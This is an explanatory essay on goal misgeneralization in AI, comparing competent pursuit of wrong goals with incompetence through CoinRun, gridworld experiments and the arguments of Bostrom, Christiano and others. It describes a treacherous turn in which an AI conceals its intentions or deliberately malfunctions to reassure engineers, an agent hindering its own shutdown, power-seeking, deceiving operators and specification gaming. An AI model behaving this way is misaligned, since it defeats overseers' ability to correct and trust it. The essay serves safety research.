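# Why competent pursuit of a wrong goal is argued to be worse than incompetence

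## How does pursuing a wrong goal differ from incompetence?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system in circumstances unlike those of its training can fail by losing its skills, or by keeping them and using them to bring about something its designers did not want. People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, treat these as separate failures, and many of them argue that the second is worse. A small video game called CoinRun provides the usual example of the second.

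### Reward, training and distribution shift

Engineers write a learning procedure that produces a modern AI system's behaviour, rather than writing out the behaviour by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) acts in an environment, often a game, and receives a number (the reward) that depends on what happens. The learning procedure adjusts the agent so that behaviour that earned more reward becomes more likely. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that turns whatever the agent observes into its next action. In CoinRun, a neural network computes that rule. After training, the policy normally stays fixed, whether or not its actions still earn reward.

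Designers choose the reward to represent what they want the system to achieve, which is the intended goal. But training tests the policy only on the situations it includes. Distribution shift is a difference between those situations and the ones the system encounters later. Some shift is hard to avoid because, in many applications, nobody can collect examples of every situation in advance.

Shift matters most when a system relies on a proxy, which is a goal or measure that tracks the intended goal in some situations and departs from it in others. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) retells a case from medicine in which a program for classifying photographs of skin lesions was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. A ruler is a decent clue as long as doctors mostly measure the lesions that worry them, but it becomes useless once they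 measure every lesion.

After a distribution shift, a system may behave incompetently, which is called capability misgeneralization, or it may keep its skills but use them for an unintended goal, which is called goal misgeneralization. Both can produce the same low score, so the score alone is often not enough to tell which one has happened.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun was originally a test of skill. According to OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, its researchers had seen agents do very well on the levels they trained on and poorly on new ones, and they wanted a game to measure the gap. The 2018 paper of the same name describes the rules. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Touching any of the fixed or moving obstacles in between kills the character. Only collecting the coin earns reward.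 The level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply of new levels is practically endless.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels of the game for 200 million time steps. The agent saw only the pixels on the screen. It received a reward of 10 for getting the coin and 0 for everything else. In every training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent became good at getting past the enemies and obstacles and reaching the end.

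The researchers then ran tests in levels where the coin lay at a random spot that the agent could reach, while the basic game stayed the same. The agent still dodged and jumped competently, but it generally ran straight past the coin to the right-hand end, where there was now nothing to collect.

"Move right" describes this behaviour much better than "get the coin" does. In training, any policy that reached the end of a level also got the coin, so both goals earned the same reward, and the reward gave no basis for selecting one over the other.

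The CoinRun agent was trained with a correct reward function, which rewarded it only for collecting coins, yet it scores badly on that reward. This distinguishes its failure, goal misgeneralization, from specification gaming, in which designers write a flawed reward and the system scores highly on it while doing something they did not want.

The same game can also produce plain incompetence. In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues illustrate this by changing the contrast of the image the agent receives. The agent then loses its skills, wherever the coin is.

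### Counting the two failures

Langosco and colleagues measured the rates of the two failures separately. On the training levels, where the coin is typically at the end, they counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck, and so reached neither the coin nor the end. On the shifted levels, where the coin's position is random, they counted goal misgeneralization when the agent reached the end without getting the coin.

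The two rates come from different sets of levels, so they can't be added together or read as shares of one total. The capability figure does not directly measure how much skill survives the shift, because it comes from unshifted levels. This limitation matters less than it might seem to, because an agent cannot reach the far end of a shifted level without getting past everything in the way, so each counted case of goal misgeneralization is itself evidence of skill.

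Accidents are a bigger nuisance. A coin at a random spot often lies on the route to the right, and an agent with no interest in coins will bump into many of them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, show how much this matters. They repeated the training and ran the agent on 50,000 shifted levels, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. Taken alone, that number suggests a mediocre coin collector. But a crude policy that cycles at random between moving right, jumping right and dropping right got the coin in 55.50%. The authors think the gap of 3.63 points plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and they show it jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. (They scored their runs differently from Langosco and colleagues, so nobody should set the two papers' rates side by side.)

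Langosco and colleagues corrected for luck by estimating how often an agent would hit the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agent, trained only with coins at the end of the level, misgeneralized somewhat less often than this baseline, so the coin may have kept a little influence over it. Shah and colleagues found hardly any influence in their replication, where the agent earned nearly identical reward over 1,000 episodes whether or not the coin was visible.

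### What "goal" means here

The word "goal" here describes behaviour and doesn't imply desire or malice. Saying that the CoinRun agent has the goal of heading right means only that "it heads right" predicts what it does across many levels.

A goal in this sense is a hypothesis about the agent's behaviour, and more than one may fit. Perhaps the agent was heading for the tall wall that always stood beside the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time, which favours "move right" over "go to the wall".

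The training method trains two parts, an actor that picks actions and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead, and the actor learns from the critic's estimates. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, before it had gone through. Whether a coin was on the screen made no discernible difference to them. So a single training run with a correct reward produced two different proxies, one in the actor and one in the critic, and neither was the coin.

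Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal definition, which turns "acts as if it had a goal" into a comparison of two explanations. Let $\tau$ be a record of what the agent did in a level. One explanation treats the policy as an agent pursuing some reward function $R$. The other treats it as a device $d$, a fixed rule for responding to observations with no goal behind it. Nobody knows which $R$ or which $d$, so each explanation averages over the candidates, weighting each one by how plausible it was beforehand ($w$ for reward functions, $v$ for devices):

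$$A(\tau)=\sum_R w(R)\,P(\tau\mid R), \qquad D(\tau)=\sum_d v(d)\,P(\tau\mid d).$$

$A(\tau)$ is the probability of the record $\tau$ if the policy is an agent, which pursues a goal, and $D(\tau)$ is its probability if the policy is a device, which blindly follows a rule. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward at test is low and $A(\tau) > D(\tau)$ on average over its behavior there. That is, the policy fails, and pursuit of a goal explains the failure better than blind rule-following does. These quantities have been computed for a small grid of squares. The sums quickly become intractable for anything large, so in CoinRun the judgment rests on watching the agent and on probes like the permeable wall.

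Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for learning systems of every kind. A system is capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well would take little training compared with learning the task from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without further tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the system is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. They state that the system need not represent a goal internally.

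Shah and colleagues require that the system be capable of the intended task, which the definition by Langosco and colleagues does not. An agent that purposefully heads for the wrong place but couldn't have done the right task anyway therefore counts as a case of goal misgeneralization for Langosco and colleagues and as a capability failure for Shah and colleagues. The CoinRun agent probably meets the stricter requirement. Armstrong and colleagues gave an agent a reward estimate that corresponded to the coin and trained it for 100,000 steps beyond the original 200 million, after which it got the coin in 71.70% of shifted levels. The exact figure deserves some caution because a company was testing its own proprietary method, but the result suggests that the agent already had most of the skill it needed to get the coin.

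### Two per cent of the levels

When every training level puts the coin at the right-hand end, training doesn't distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end. Adding levels with the coin elsewhere can help. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. Randomizing just 2% of levels sharply reduced how often agents missed the coin and ran to the end, even though running right still earned the full reward in at least 98% of levels. More randomization reduced the rate further. Shah and colleagues also found that a little variation was enough. Their agent, trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level, went on to find coins anywhere.

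The 2% figure is not special, though. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that Langosco and colleagues tried no share between zero and 2%. In three small maze games of their own, ordinary training needed such levels to make up about 1% of the total in one game and about 10% in the other two.

They also prove a result that explains why a threshold should exist. The total reward is scaled to run from 0 to 1 in every level, and $\alpha$ is the share of training levels in which chasing the proxy can cost the agent reward. A policy that chases the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average shortfall is at most $\alpha$. Real training stops at a policy that is only approximately the best, say within $\varepsilon$ of it, so if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training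 can stop at the proxy-chasing policy. The theorem does not show that it will, since it leaves out the learning procedure's own tendencies.

The remedy also required the designers to realize that they should vary the coin's position. Shah and colleagues regard this as the core difficulty, because a training set holds countless features fixed and no one can list in advance all the ones that will matter.

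### The two necessary conditions

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that goal misgeneralization requires. First, the training environment must be diverse enough to produce robust skills. Otherwise, learning procedures tend to memorize sequences of actions that fail in a new setting, which is ordinary incompetence. Second, a proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it at test. Without such a proxy, a policy that earned high reward in training has no wrong goal to carry over.

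Diversity in training can help cause this problem or cure it, depending on what varies. The CoinRun agent trained on a hundred thousand level layouts and learned to cope with almost any terrain, but it learned nothing about where coins can be because the coin never moved.

The paper stresses that these conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and its 2% experiment supports this. Both conditions held, since the agents had varied training and "move right" matched "get the coin" in nearly every training level but not at test, yet most of the failure went away. The paper attributes the outcome mainly to inductive bias, the tendency of a learning procedure to settle on some solutions over others that fit the training equally well. It predicts that agents will learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is easier to learn, for instance because it depends on simpler features or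 is rewarded more often during training.

Langosco and colleagues call the two conditions quite weak, since almost every real-world problem needs varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. This is a reason to expect the failure outside games, but it does not show how common the failure is. The CoinRun researchers moved the coin on purpose. Shah and colleagues likewise designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, and they acknowledge that such examples provide little evidence of how likely it is in practice.

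## What exactly is the argument, and who makes it?

A CoinRun agent that runs past its coin scores zero, and so does one that falls into the first pit. The game illustrates the difference between the two failures but doesn't show that either is worse. Writers began arguing that competent pursuit of a wrong goal is worse before anyone had demonstrated goal misgeneralization in a trained agent, and they differ in what they claim and how confidently they claim it.

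### From Bostrom to the experiments

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, imagines a future in which driverless trucks crash and military drones fire at civilians. Investigators trace the accidents to errors of judgment by the AI systems in control. Engineers build smarter systems, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Then a research group tests a much more general system in a closed environment, sees its behaviour become more reassuring as its intelligence rises, and lets it out, with disastrous results. Bostrom draws the tentative lesson that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous", but he doesn't say how smart a system has to be before the pattern reverses.

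He calls the reversal a treacherous turn. In one version, the system cooperates while it is weak because it plans to strike once it is strong. In another, the AI starts with no such plan. Its final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy, and at first it can do this only by being helpful and earning money. It gets better at both, and eventually works out that it could make the sponsor happy more reliably by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Its goal hasn't changed, but it now has the skill to achieve it in a terrible way.

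Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguished the two failures in nearly their present form in a 2018 essay on systems that must never fail too badly. He called a failure benign when a system meets a situation it can't handle and performs poorly, perhaps erratically, and malign when the system stays competent but applies its intelligence to an unintended goal.

Christiano conceded that even benign failures may pose an existential risk in high-stakes situations, just as human incompetence may. In his view, malign failures differ because they are dangerous even without a high-stakes situation or some other destructive technology. They systematically favour the system's goals over human values. On this account, an erratic system controlling a terrible weapon might do as much damage as a competent system with a wrong goal, but much of the danger would come from the weapon.

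Christiano also thought malign failures were less likely than benign ones, and acknowledged that the distinction between them can be unclear. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants, then searches through every possible strategy for the one that best satisfies that prediction. A slightly wrong prediction is a mistake of competence, but the search leads the system to pursue a wrong goal skillfully.

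Vladimir Mikulik added an explicit ranking in a short 2019 note, where he also argued that more robustness is not always good. He wrote that an agent keeping its capabilities while pursuing the wrong objective "seems in general more dangerous" than it losing them, since a sufficiently capable agent might hinder human attempts to shut it down. He noted that this example requires the agent's skills to carry over to situations where people are trying to shut it down.

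The researchers who demonstrated the failure in trained systems made weaker claims. Langosco and colleagues wrote only that goal misgeneralization "might be more dangerous" than capability failure, and Shah and colleagues that it can lead to significantly worse outcomes than random behaviour. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) more firmly attribute catastrophic risk to "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence". However, their claim is about a mathematical model under stated conditions, in which a very capable agent maximizes a fixed goal that depends only on outcomes.

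### The four premises

These authors' reasons fit together into one argument, though none of them lays it out in this form:

1. Competence can reach bad states that incompetence cannot.
2. The harm from a wrong goal grows with optimization strength, which is how thoroughly a system searches for and reaches states that score highly on its goal.
3. Incompetent failures limit their own damage, and they shrink as systems improve.
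4. People notice and correct incompetence more easily than they notice and correct the competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

Therefore, the competent pursuit of a wrong goal is worse than incompetence.

Langosco and colleagues state the first premise most plainly. They write that an agent that capably pursues an incorrect goal can use its capabilities to reach "arbitrarily bad states", while capability failures carry only the risk of accidents. But calling harm an accident describes how it happens and doesn't limit its size, so the contrast needs some further reason to expect accidents to be small.

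Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If the agent acts at random, it may cause some small hiccups, but it would need significant competence just to propose a code change that anyone would accept. The lack of skill that causes the failure therefore also limits the damage. But this depends on somebody checking the agent's proposals. An agent that could write directly to the live control software might do a lot of harm with random edits.

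Their mathematical model also assumes part of the premise. Performance counts as catastrophic only if its value falls below a threshold, and they set that threshold no higher than $V_0$, the best expected value available to a policy that contains no information about its environment or its designer's preferences. By definition, then, the best of these ignorant policies is not catastrophic on average. They have in mind settings where ignorance is harmless, such as a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, which would fall over and lie there. The definition doesn't show that real deployments are like this.

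The second premise, about growth, goes beyond the first because a skilled system with a wrong goal might reach a bad state that an unskilled one can't, but do no more harm as its skill increases further. In CoinRun, once an agent misses the coin every time, becoming a better runner cannot lower its score any further. Langosco and colleagues warn that agents pursuing imperfect proxies may fail suddenly and catastrophically as their capabilities increase, and Shah and colleagues expect that coherent pursuit of an unintended goal could be catastrophic in more powerful systems. Bostrom makes a similar claim in the second half of his sentence. Whether harm keeps growing depends on conditions that Marklund and colleagues, among others, have tried to identify through formal results.

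The third premise makes one claim about how large incompetent failures are and another about how they will change as systems improve. The grid example supports the first claim. Bostrom's example of trucks that crash less often as they get smarter supports the second. A reader of Mikulik's note extended the comparison to alignment failures, saying that these should get worse as systems are scaled up, while capability failures should go away.

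People disagreed about this from early on. In an online discussion of Christiano's work, one participant argued that a system trying to do what people want would make mistakes, but probably small ones. Another replied that some problems of competence are urgent, such as a well-meaning AI being unable to defend its users' values against manipulation by other AI systems. In a separate exchange, Christiano acknowledged that a benign system might still blow up the world because it wasn't competent enough.

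Improvement may also make each failure more severe. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) starts from the observation that people entrust more capable AI with more consequential tasks. If a system makes a tenth as many errors but each does a hundred times as much harm, the expected harm rises tenfold. So the third premise requires the failure rate to fall faster than the harm per failure rises.

The fourth premise, about noticing, has the least support. It appears mainly in Bostrom's story, where crashes are public and investigators find their causes, while the dangerous system passes every test. He adds that such a system might even malfunction on purpose, in a way that reassures the engineers and leads them to trust the next system more. Christiano's essay partly disagrees. He thought researchers who looked inside a neural network would have much better prospects of catching malign failures than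 benign ones. He reasoned that a competent failure has to use abilities developed in training, so the relevant parts of the network should be active on the training data, where researchers can study them. But he called the discussion extremely subtle, and researchers would still have to make the method work.

### Three meanings of "worse"

Someone who calls the competent pursuit of a wrong goal "worse" may be talking about its worst case, the harm to expect from it today, or how that harm changes as systems improve. The premises support these claims to very different degrees.

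The worst-case claim is that the worst outcome a wrong goal could produce is more harmful than the worst outcome incompetence could produce. It needs only the premise about reach, and it is the claim that Langosco and colleagues' remark about arbitrarily bad states most directly supports. It is not a claim about how often such outcomes occur. Christiano's concession also weakens it, because where a single blunder can set off a catastrophe, the two worst cases may be equally bad. The claim is strongest where a system would need skill to cause a disaster.

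Expected harm today is a matter of frequency as well as severity. Let $p$ be the number of failures of one kind in a year and $h$ the average harm that each one does. Competent pursuit of a wrong goal is then worse than incompetence if

$$p_{\text{goal}}\,h_{\text{goal}} > p_{\text{incompetence}}\,h_{\text{incompetence}}.$$

The premises about reach and growth are reasons to think that $h_{\text{goal}}$ is or will become large. The other two mostly concern the right-hand side. None of the four gives a value for $p_{\text{goal}}$. If each failure from a wrong goal did ten times as much harm as one from incompetence, but such failures happened a hundredth as often, incompetence would still do ten times as much harm overall.

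This is the hardest of the three claims to establish from the argument. Christiano, as noted, thought malign failures less likely. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found examples of goal misgeneralization only in demonstrations, not in deployed systems. It also questions how clearly the two failures can be separated outside the laboratory, since a wrong goal may often cause a capability failure too. When it does, developers would see the system perform poorly and be unlikely to deploy it. That is some reason to expect a low $p_{\text{goal}}$, though it offers no protection against a system that performs well until its circumstances change.

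Harm from incompetence already has a large research literature. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, cite critics of predictive policing who object to models that learn shallow or biased associations from their data, and similar concerns about healthcare and facial recognition. Jha et al. distinguish "harms from misdirected competence" from "harms from incompetence" without ranking them, and show that the two concerns can lead researchers to want opposite things. Researchers worried about misinformation may want language models to make fewer false statements, while those worried about AI systems taking control from humans may object to the same improvement, unless it comes with specific safeguards, because it makes the models more competent.

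The trend claim is that wrong goals will do more harm, relative to incompetence, as systems improve. It depends on the premise that harm grows with optimization strength and on the part of the third premise about incompetent failures shrinking. The premise about noticing also supports it, since in Bostrom's story accidents become rarer because people notice them and build better systems. Bostrom's sentence and the comparison by Mikulik's reader are both claims about a trend.

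Wrong goals can cause a growing share of the damage while incompetence still causes most of it. Someone who cites this year's accidents and someone who worries about much more capable systems may therefore both be right. But the trend alone isn't enough to predict when wrong goals would overtake incompetence, and it would reverse if systems took on riskier work faster than they became reliable. It is unclear which claim Mikulik meant by "in general". His example, an agent that interferes with its own shutdown, mostly supports the claim about the worst case.

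### What the premises take for granted

The premise about growth assumes that a system pursues its wrong goal consistently, so that its skill adds up across steps and runs. A system that did a different wrong thing on every run could still cause damage, but it would waste much of its effort. *The Hot Mess of AI* tests this assumption by measuring error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that varies between repeated runs of the same task. Across all the tasks and leading models it covers, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. The paper predicts that future AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, and that consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal is less likely. If so, capable systems could fail in ways that look much more like incompetence than the argument implies.

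The argument also requires that the system be able to reach bad states, which depends on its surroundings as well as its skill. Some wrong goals do almost no harm. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which it asked a user for the values of two unknown variables and then did the arithmetic. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, it asked questions like "What's 6?" before answering. It had apparently learned the goal of asking at least one question, which wasted a moment of the user's time. In a maze game that Langosco and colleagues built, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The agent trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it tended to collect all of them before opening the remaining chests, which gained it nothing and mainly caused delay.

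*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines why sceptics doubt the step from wrong goals to catastrophe. The definitions of misalignment it compares share only the idea that an AI's goals or behaviour are unintended or undesirable from a human perspective. An AI that asks what 6 is, when nobody intended it to, meets that description. The usual argument linking misalignment to catastrophe is that power is useful for almost any goal, so even a system with a dull goal may seek it. Langosco and colleagues mention that systems which competently pursue a misaligned goal may tend to seek power and deceive their operators. Such a system would become able to cause bad outcomes.

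The last assumption in the argument is that people cannot simply correct the system once they see what it is doing. Mikulik's agent resists correction by hindering its shutdown, and Bostrom's hides its intentions until resistance will succeed. But a system doesn't have to resist if it does the damage before anyone can correct it, as another of Shah and colleagues' experiments shows. Their agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While it was unskilled, it rarely felled any, and there were usually ten trees. As it became good at chopping, it usually cleared them all. It kept learning throughout, and after a long period of almost no reward it learned to chop only when trees were plentiful, so the trees recovered. In other runs, the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, so when the agent again cut down every tree, none could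 grow back, whatever it learned afterwards.

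## Can a competent agent do worse than one that does nothing?

If a competent agent can reach bad states that an incompetent one cannot, a competent agent with a wrong goal should sometimes do worse than an agent that never acts. Small games are a good place to check this because every agent gets a score, even one that does nothing.

### Following the wrong guide

The clearest case comes from a simulated three-dimensional world that DeepMind researchers built to study imitation, described in *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission* (2023). An agent crosses bumpy ground with obstacles to visit several large coloured spheres in a circuit. The order of the circuit changes between episodes, and the agent can go round in either direction. The first sphere it enters always earns 1 point, since a circuit can start anywhere. After that, each correct sphere adds a point and each wrong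 one subtracts one. An episode lasts 1,800 time steps.

In training, the agent was often accompanied by a bot that knew the correct order and disappeared partway through the episode. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the route once the bot had gone. Its reward depended only on its own visits to the spheres, not on following the bot.

Shah and colleagues made this agent fail in two ways. When they flipped its view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is an example of capability misgeneralization. They then restored the view and replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", a bot that always moves to an incorrect next sphere. The agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and kept losing points. The agent's observations included its most recent reward, so it had the information it needed to stop following the bot. Ideally it would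 have taken one penalty and then started exploring for itself.

Doing nothing or acting randomly in this world usually scores 0 or 1. Over 100 test runs in worlds with five spheres, the agent paired with the anti-expert did far worse than a random policy. The rules give an idea of how much worse. An agent that enters $k$ spheres behind an anti-expert gains a point for the first and loses one for each of the others, so its score is

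$$1-(k-1)=2-k.$$

By the third sphere, an agent following an anti-expert already has a lower score than one that never moved. An expert bot averaged 23.5 points per episode in a flat world of the same size without obstacles. At that pace, an agent following an anti-expert would finish at about −20. This rough estimate probably overstates the loss, because the test worlds had obstacles that slow movement.

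A total like that is hard to reach by chance. Five spheres allow twelve different circuits, not counting direction. One is correct, and exactly one of the other eleven is wrong at every step. (If the correct circuit is a pentagon, the completely wrong one is the five-pointed star inside it.) A blind guess is therefore as unlikely to produce the completely wrong circuit as the correct one. The agent did the navigating but didn't have the correct order. That order was in the program of the anti-expert, a bot that needs it to avoid the correct next sphere every time.

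The agent's score depends on its partner. In *Cultural transmission videos*, a page of recordings from the same experiment, the agent does about as well as the expert when it follows the expert. It scores about the same as random movement when it follows a bot that moves at random or has no partner. "Follow the partner" is the wrong goal in all these runs, but it causes heavy losses only when the partner leads the agent into them.

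The losses also depend on how heavily the game's designers chose to penalize mistakes. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an earlier version of the task on a flat grid, with an adjustable penalty for visiting goals in the wrong order. The penalty was meant to discourage exploring alone so that agents would learn from others, and without it they didn't. With a large penalty, agents that made many mistakes learned to take the guaranteed point for the first goal and avoid all the rest. Their caution limited their losses, but they had to learn it from the penalties. If wrong spheres carried no penalty in the three-dimensional game, the agent following the anti-expert would keep its first point and do no worse than an idle one.

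### Felling the last tree

Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping game, Tree Gridworld, has no penalties, and the harm lies in the state that the agent leaves behind. The game starts with ten trees on a grid of ten by ten squares, and the agent earns 1 point for each tree it fells. Whenever $n$ trees are standing and $n$ is less than ten, a new tree appears with probability

$$r=\max\left(r_{\min},\; r_{\max}\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log(1+10)}\right).$$

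In the main experiment, $r_{\max}$ was 0.3 and $r_{\min}$ was one in a million. This makes the probability about 0.29 with nine trees standing and about 0.09 with one. With no trees, the logarithm is zero, so the probability falls to $r_{\min}$. Cutting down the last tree therefore lengthens the average wait for a new one from about 12 steps to a million.

The agent played 256 copies of the game at once. To follow its progress, the researchers measured its "affinity" for trees on a scale where 0 roughly matches a random policy and 1 a policy that always goes for the trees. They measured this separately for each number of trees, and found the following sequence:

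1. While the agent is unskilled and about ten trees are standing, any improvement at chopping pays, so the reward gives no basis for choosing between "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible".
2. It becomes skilled enough to seek out trees even when only one to three are left, and most copies of the game lose their whole forest.
3. Its affinity falls to nearly zero when one to three trees remain, and the forest begins to recover. Eventually it mostly leaves the trees alone until at least seven are standing, and the grid usually holds between six and nine.

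The newly skilled agent never earns less reward than an idle one. No action in this game loses points, so the idle agent's total stays at zero, and the skilled agent collects at least some points as it clears the forest. But the idle agent still has ten trees, which a better policy could start harvesting at any time.

The clumsy beginner earns a little reward and leaves the forest standing. With $r_{\min}$ at zero, the skilled agent's total could never rise again once it had cleared the forest, while the beginner would keep earning a little for as long as its forest lasted. The skilled agent would therefore score higher in a short test, but the beginner would overtake it in a long enough run.

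The agent may not have had a wrong goal at all. An agent that pursued a large long-term harvest, but had never experienced a bare grid, might also clear the forest. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour, so the case counts either way. But learning how trees grow back would stop an ignorant agent from clearing the forest, and might not stop one whose goal was to chop as fast as possible.

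### Wrong goals that mostly waste time

In Monster Gridworld, another of Shah and colleagues' games, five monsters chase the agent around a grid that also holds five apples and five shields. The agent gains 1 point for each apple. It loses a point if a monster catches it, unless it has a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. The best plan is to concentrate on shields until the monsters are gone, then on apples.

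The researchers trained an agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters are almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. It often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. It collected fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes, which include some time without monsters, nearly eliminated the difference.

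Once the last monster is gone, the agent can no longer lose points, so its wrong goal only makes it miss apples. Inaction is a safe baseline only when nothing is attacking. An agent that stood still from the start without a shield would lose a point whenever a monster caught it.

In Keys and Chests, a maze with no monsters, Langosco and colleagues' agent collected more keys than it could use. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. Collecting the extra keys usually reduced the agent's reward only slightly. The training method discounts a reward by 0.1% for each step of delay, so a chest opened 100 steps late still counts for about 90% of its value. The agent occasionally lost more because it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it already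 held, which are displayed in the top right corner of the screen, and left chests unopened.

In Langosco and colleagues' other mazes, the agent is a mouse. In one version, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the mouse still went to that corner when the researchers put the cheese somewhere else. The mouse did better when the cheese could appear in a wider region around the corner during training, but it kept using location as a clue until that region was quite large. Still, a mouse that reaches the corner without finding the cheese does no worse than one that never moves.

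Another version trained the mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, a count that excludes trials where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designers cared about the colour or the shape, and the training reward is consistent with either.

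An agent's path can show whether it failed through incompetence or by competently pursuing the wrong goal, even when the two failures earn the same score. Langosco and colleagues tested their formal definition on a 20 by 20 grid, using routes they constructed. Some routes led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be. Others wandered at random unless they crossed a memorized path. The calculated probability that a route came from a goal-directed agent was 0.9999 for the efficient routes and about 0.07 for the wandering ones. But the grid awards 1 for the goal square and 0 for every other square, so neither kind of failure could score less than standing still.

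CoinRun has the same minimum score, and an agent that always runs right does better on average than an idle one because it sometimes hits the coin by accident.

| Game | What the agent pursued | Result | Result of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured spheres, with anti-expert | Following its partner | A growing negative score | 0 |
| Tree Gridworld | Chopping as fast as possible | Some reward, then a bare grid | No reward, but ten trees |
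| Monster Gridworld | Shields as well as apples | Fewer apples | Repeated losses to monsters |
| Keys and Chests | Collecting keys | Delayed or unopened chests | 0 |
| Maze with cheese | Reaching the corner | Usually no cheese | 0 |
| CoinRun | Moving right | 0, unless it hits the coin by accident | 0 |

### When skill makes the outcome worse

An agent with a wrong goal can do worse than one that does nothing only if the environment contains states worse than the starting point. CoinRun and the mazes have no such states, so greater skill cannot lower the score. For the agent to also do worse than an incompetent one, the worse states must be hard to reach without skill. The environment with monsters doesn't meet this second condition, because monsters come to the agent however incompetent it is. The environments with spheres and trees do meet it, because an agent has to navigate well to enter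 twenty wrong spheres, and has to be good at finding trees to be able to cut down the last one.

The goal also has to point towards the bad states, as it did with the anti-expert but not with the random bot. Shah and colleagues give an example of how this can happen without a hostile guide. An assistant learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's own weights are $(-1,-5,-3)$, so she dislikes all three, and stops most of all. But both times she chose a non-stop night flight, and weights of $(1,-5,2)$ explain her choices just as well. An assistant that learns those weights prefers expensive flights and night flights, and in the test case it books the worst flight on the list. A random choice might also have picked that flight, but would sometimes have picked a better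 one. To book the worst flight reliably, an assistant must be able to rank flights and must have the ranking partly reversed.

Shah and colleagues also discuss an example from a real product, though they are unsure how to classify it. InstructGPT is a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, the untuned GPT-3 only produced more questions, which would not help a thief, while InstructGPT gave practical advice. InstructGPT's greater skill at answering made its response more harmful, but its goal may not have misgeneralized. The people who rated answers during training had instructions to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they may have rewarded answers like this one, which would make it a case of specification gaming.

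The games show that competent failure can be worse than incompetent failure, but they provide very little evidence about whether it usually is in deployed systems. A game's designers decide how bad its worst state is and how much skill it takes to reach it. No rulebook specifies these facts for a power grid or a hospital, and general theorems about proxies rest on assumptions that someone would have to check in each setting.

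Some of the failures also took work to produce, as one of the researchers recalled from memory in a discussion of *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post about the research. The agent that followed the anti-expert did so without any adjustments, but Monster Gridworld needed quite a lot of them. At first the agent learned to run away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the team made the monsters faster. Tree Gridworld began as a version of the same game, but the agent typically failed to learn even to collect shields, and the team eventually removed them.

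In one of the other attempts, which were left out of the paper, the researchers guessed that a language model trained to summarize news might learn the goal of stating facts about the world, and would invent some when summarizing essays that contained none. The model did sometimes make things up, but one researcher's overall impression was that "it does weird stuff", not that it was competently pursuing a wrong goal.

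## Why would stronger optimization of a wrong goal do more harm?

The harm in most of these games soon reaches a limit, however skilled the agent becomes. Anyone who claims that harm grows with optimization strength therefore has to explain why a better optimizer would keep making things worse. The usual explanation is that resources are limited, so a system can keep increasing one thing only by taking resources from other things, which may count for nothing under a wrong goal.

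### What happens to the features a proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their world has $L$ features that a person values, and more of any feature is better. A robot can change the features, but each has a minimum value, and a cost function that increases with every feature limits how much of everything there can be at once. The person can't write down everything that matters, so she gives the robot a proxy that depends on only some of the features. The robot then changes the world in whatever way makes the proxy as high as possible.

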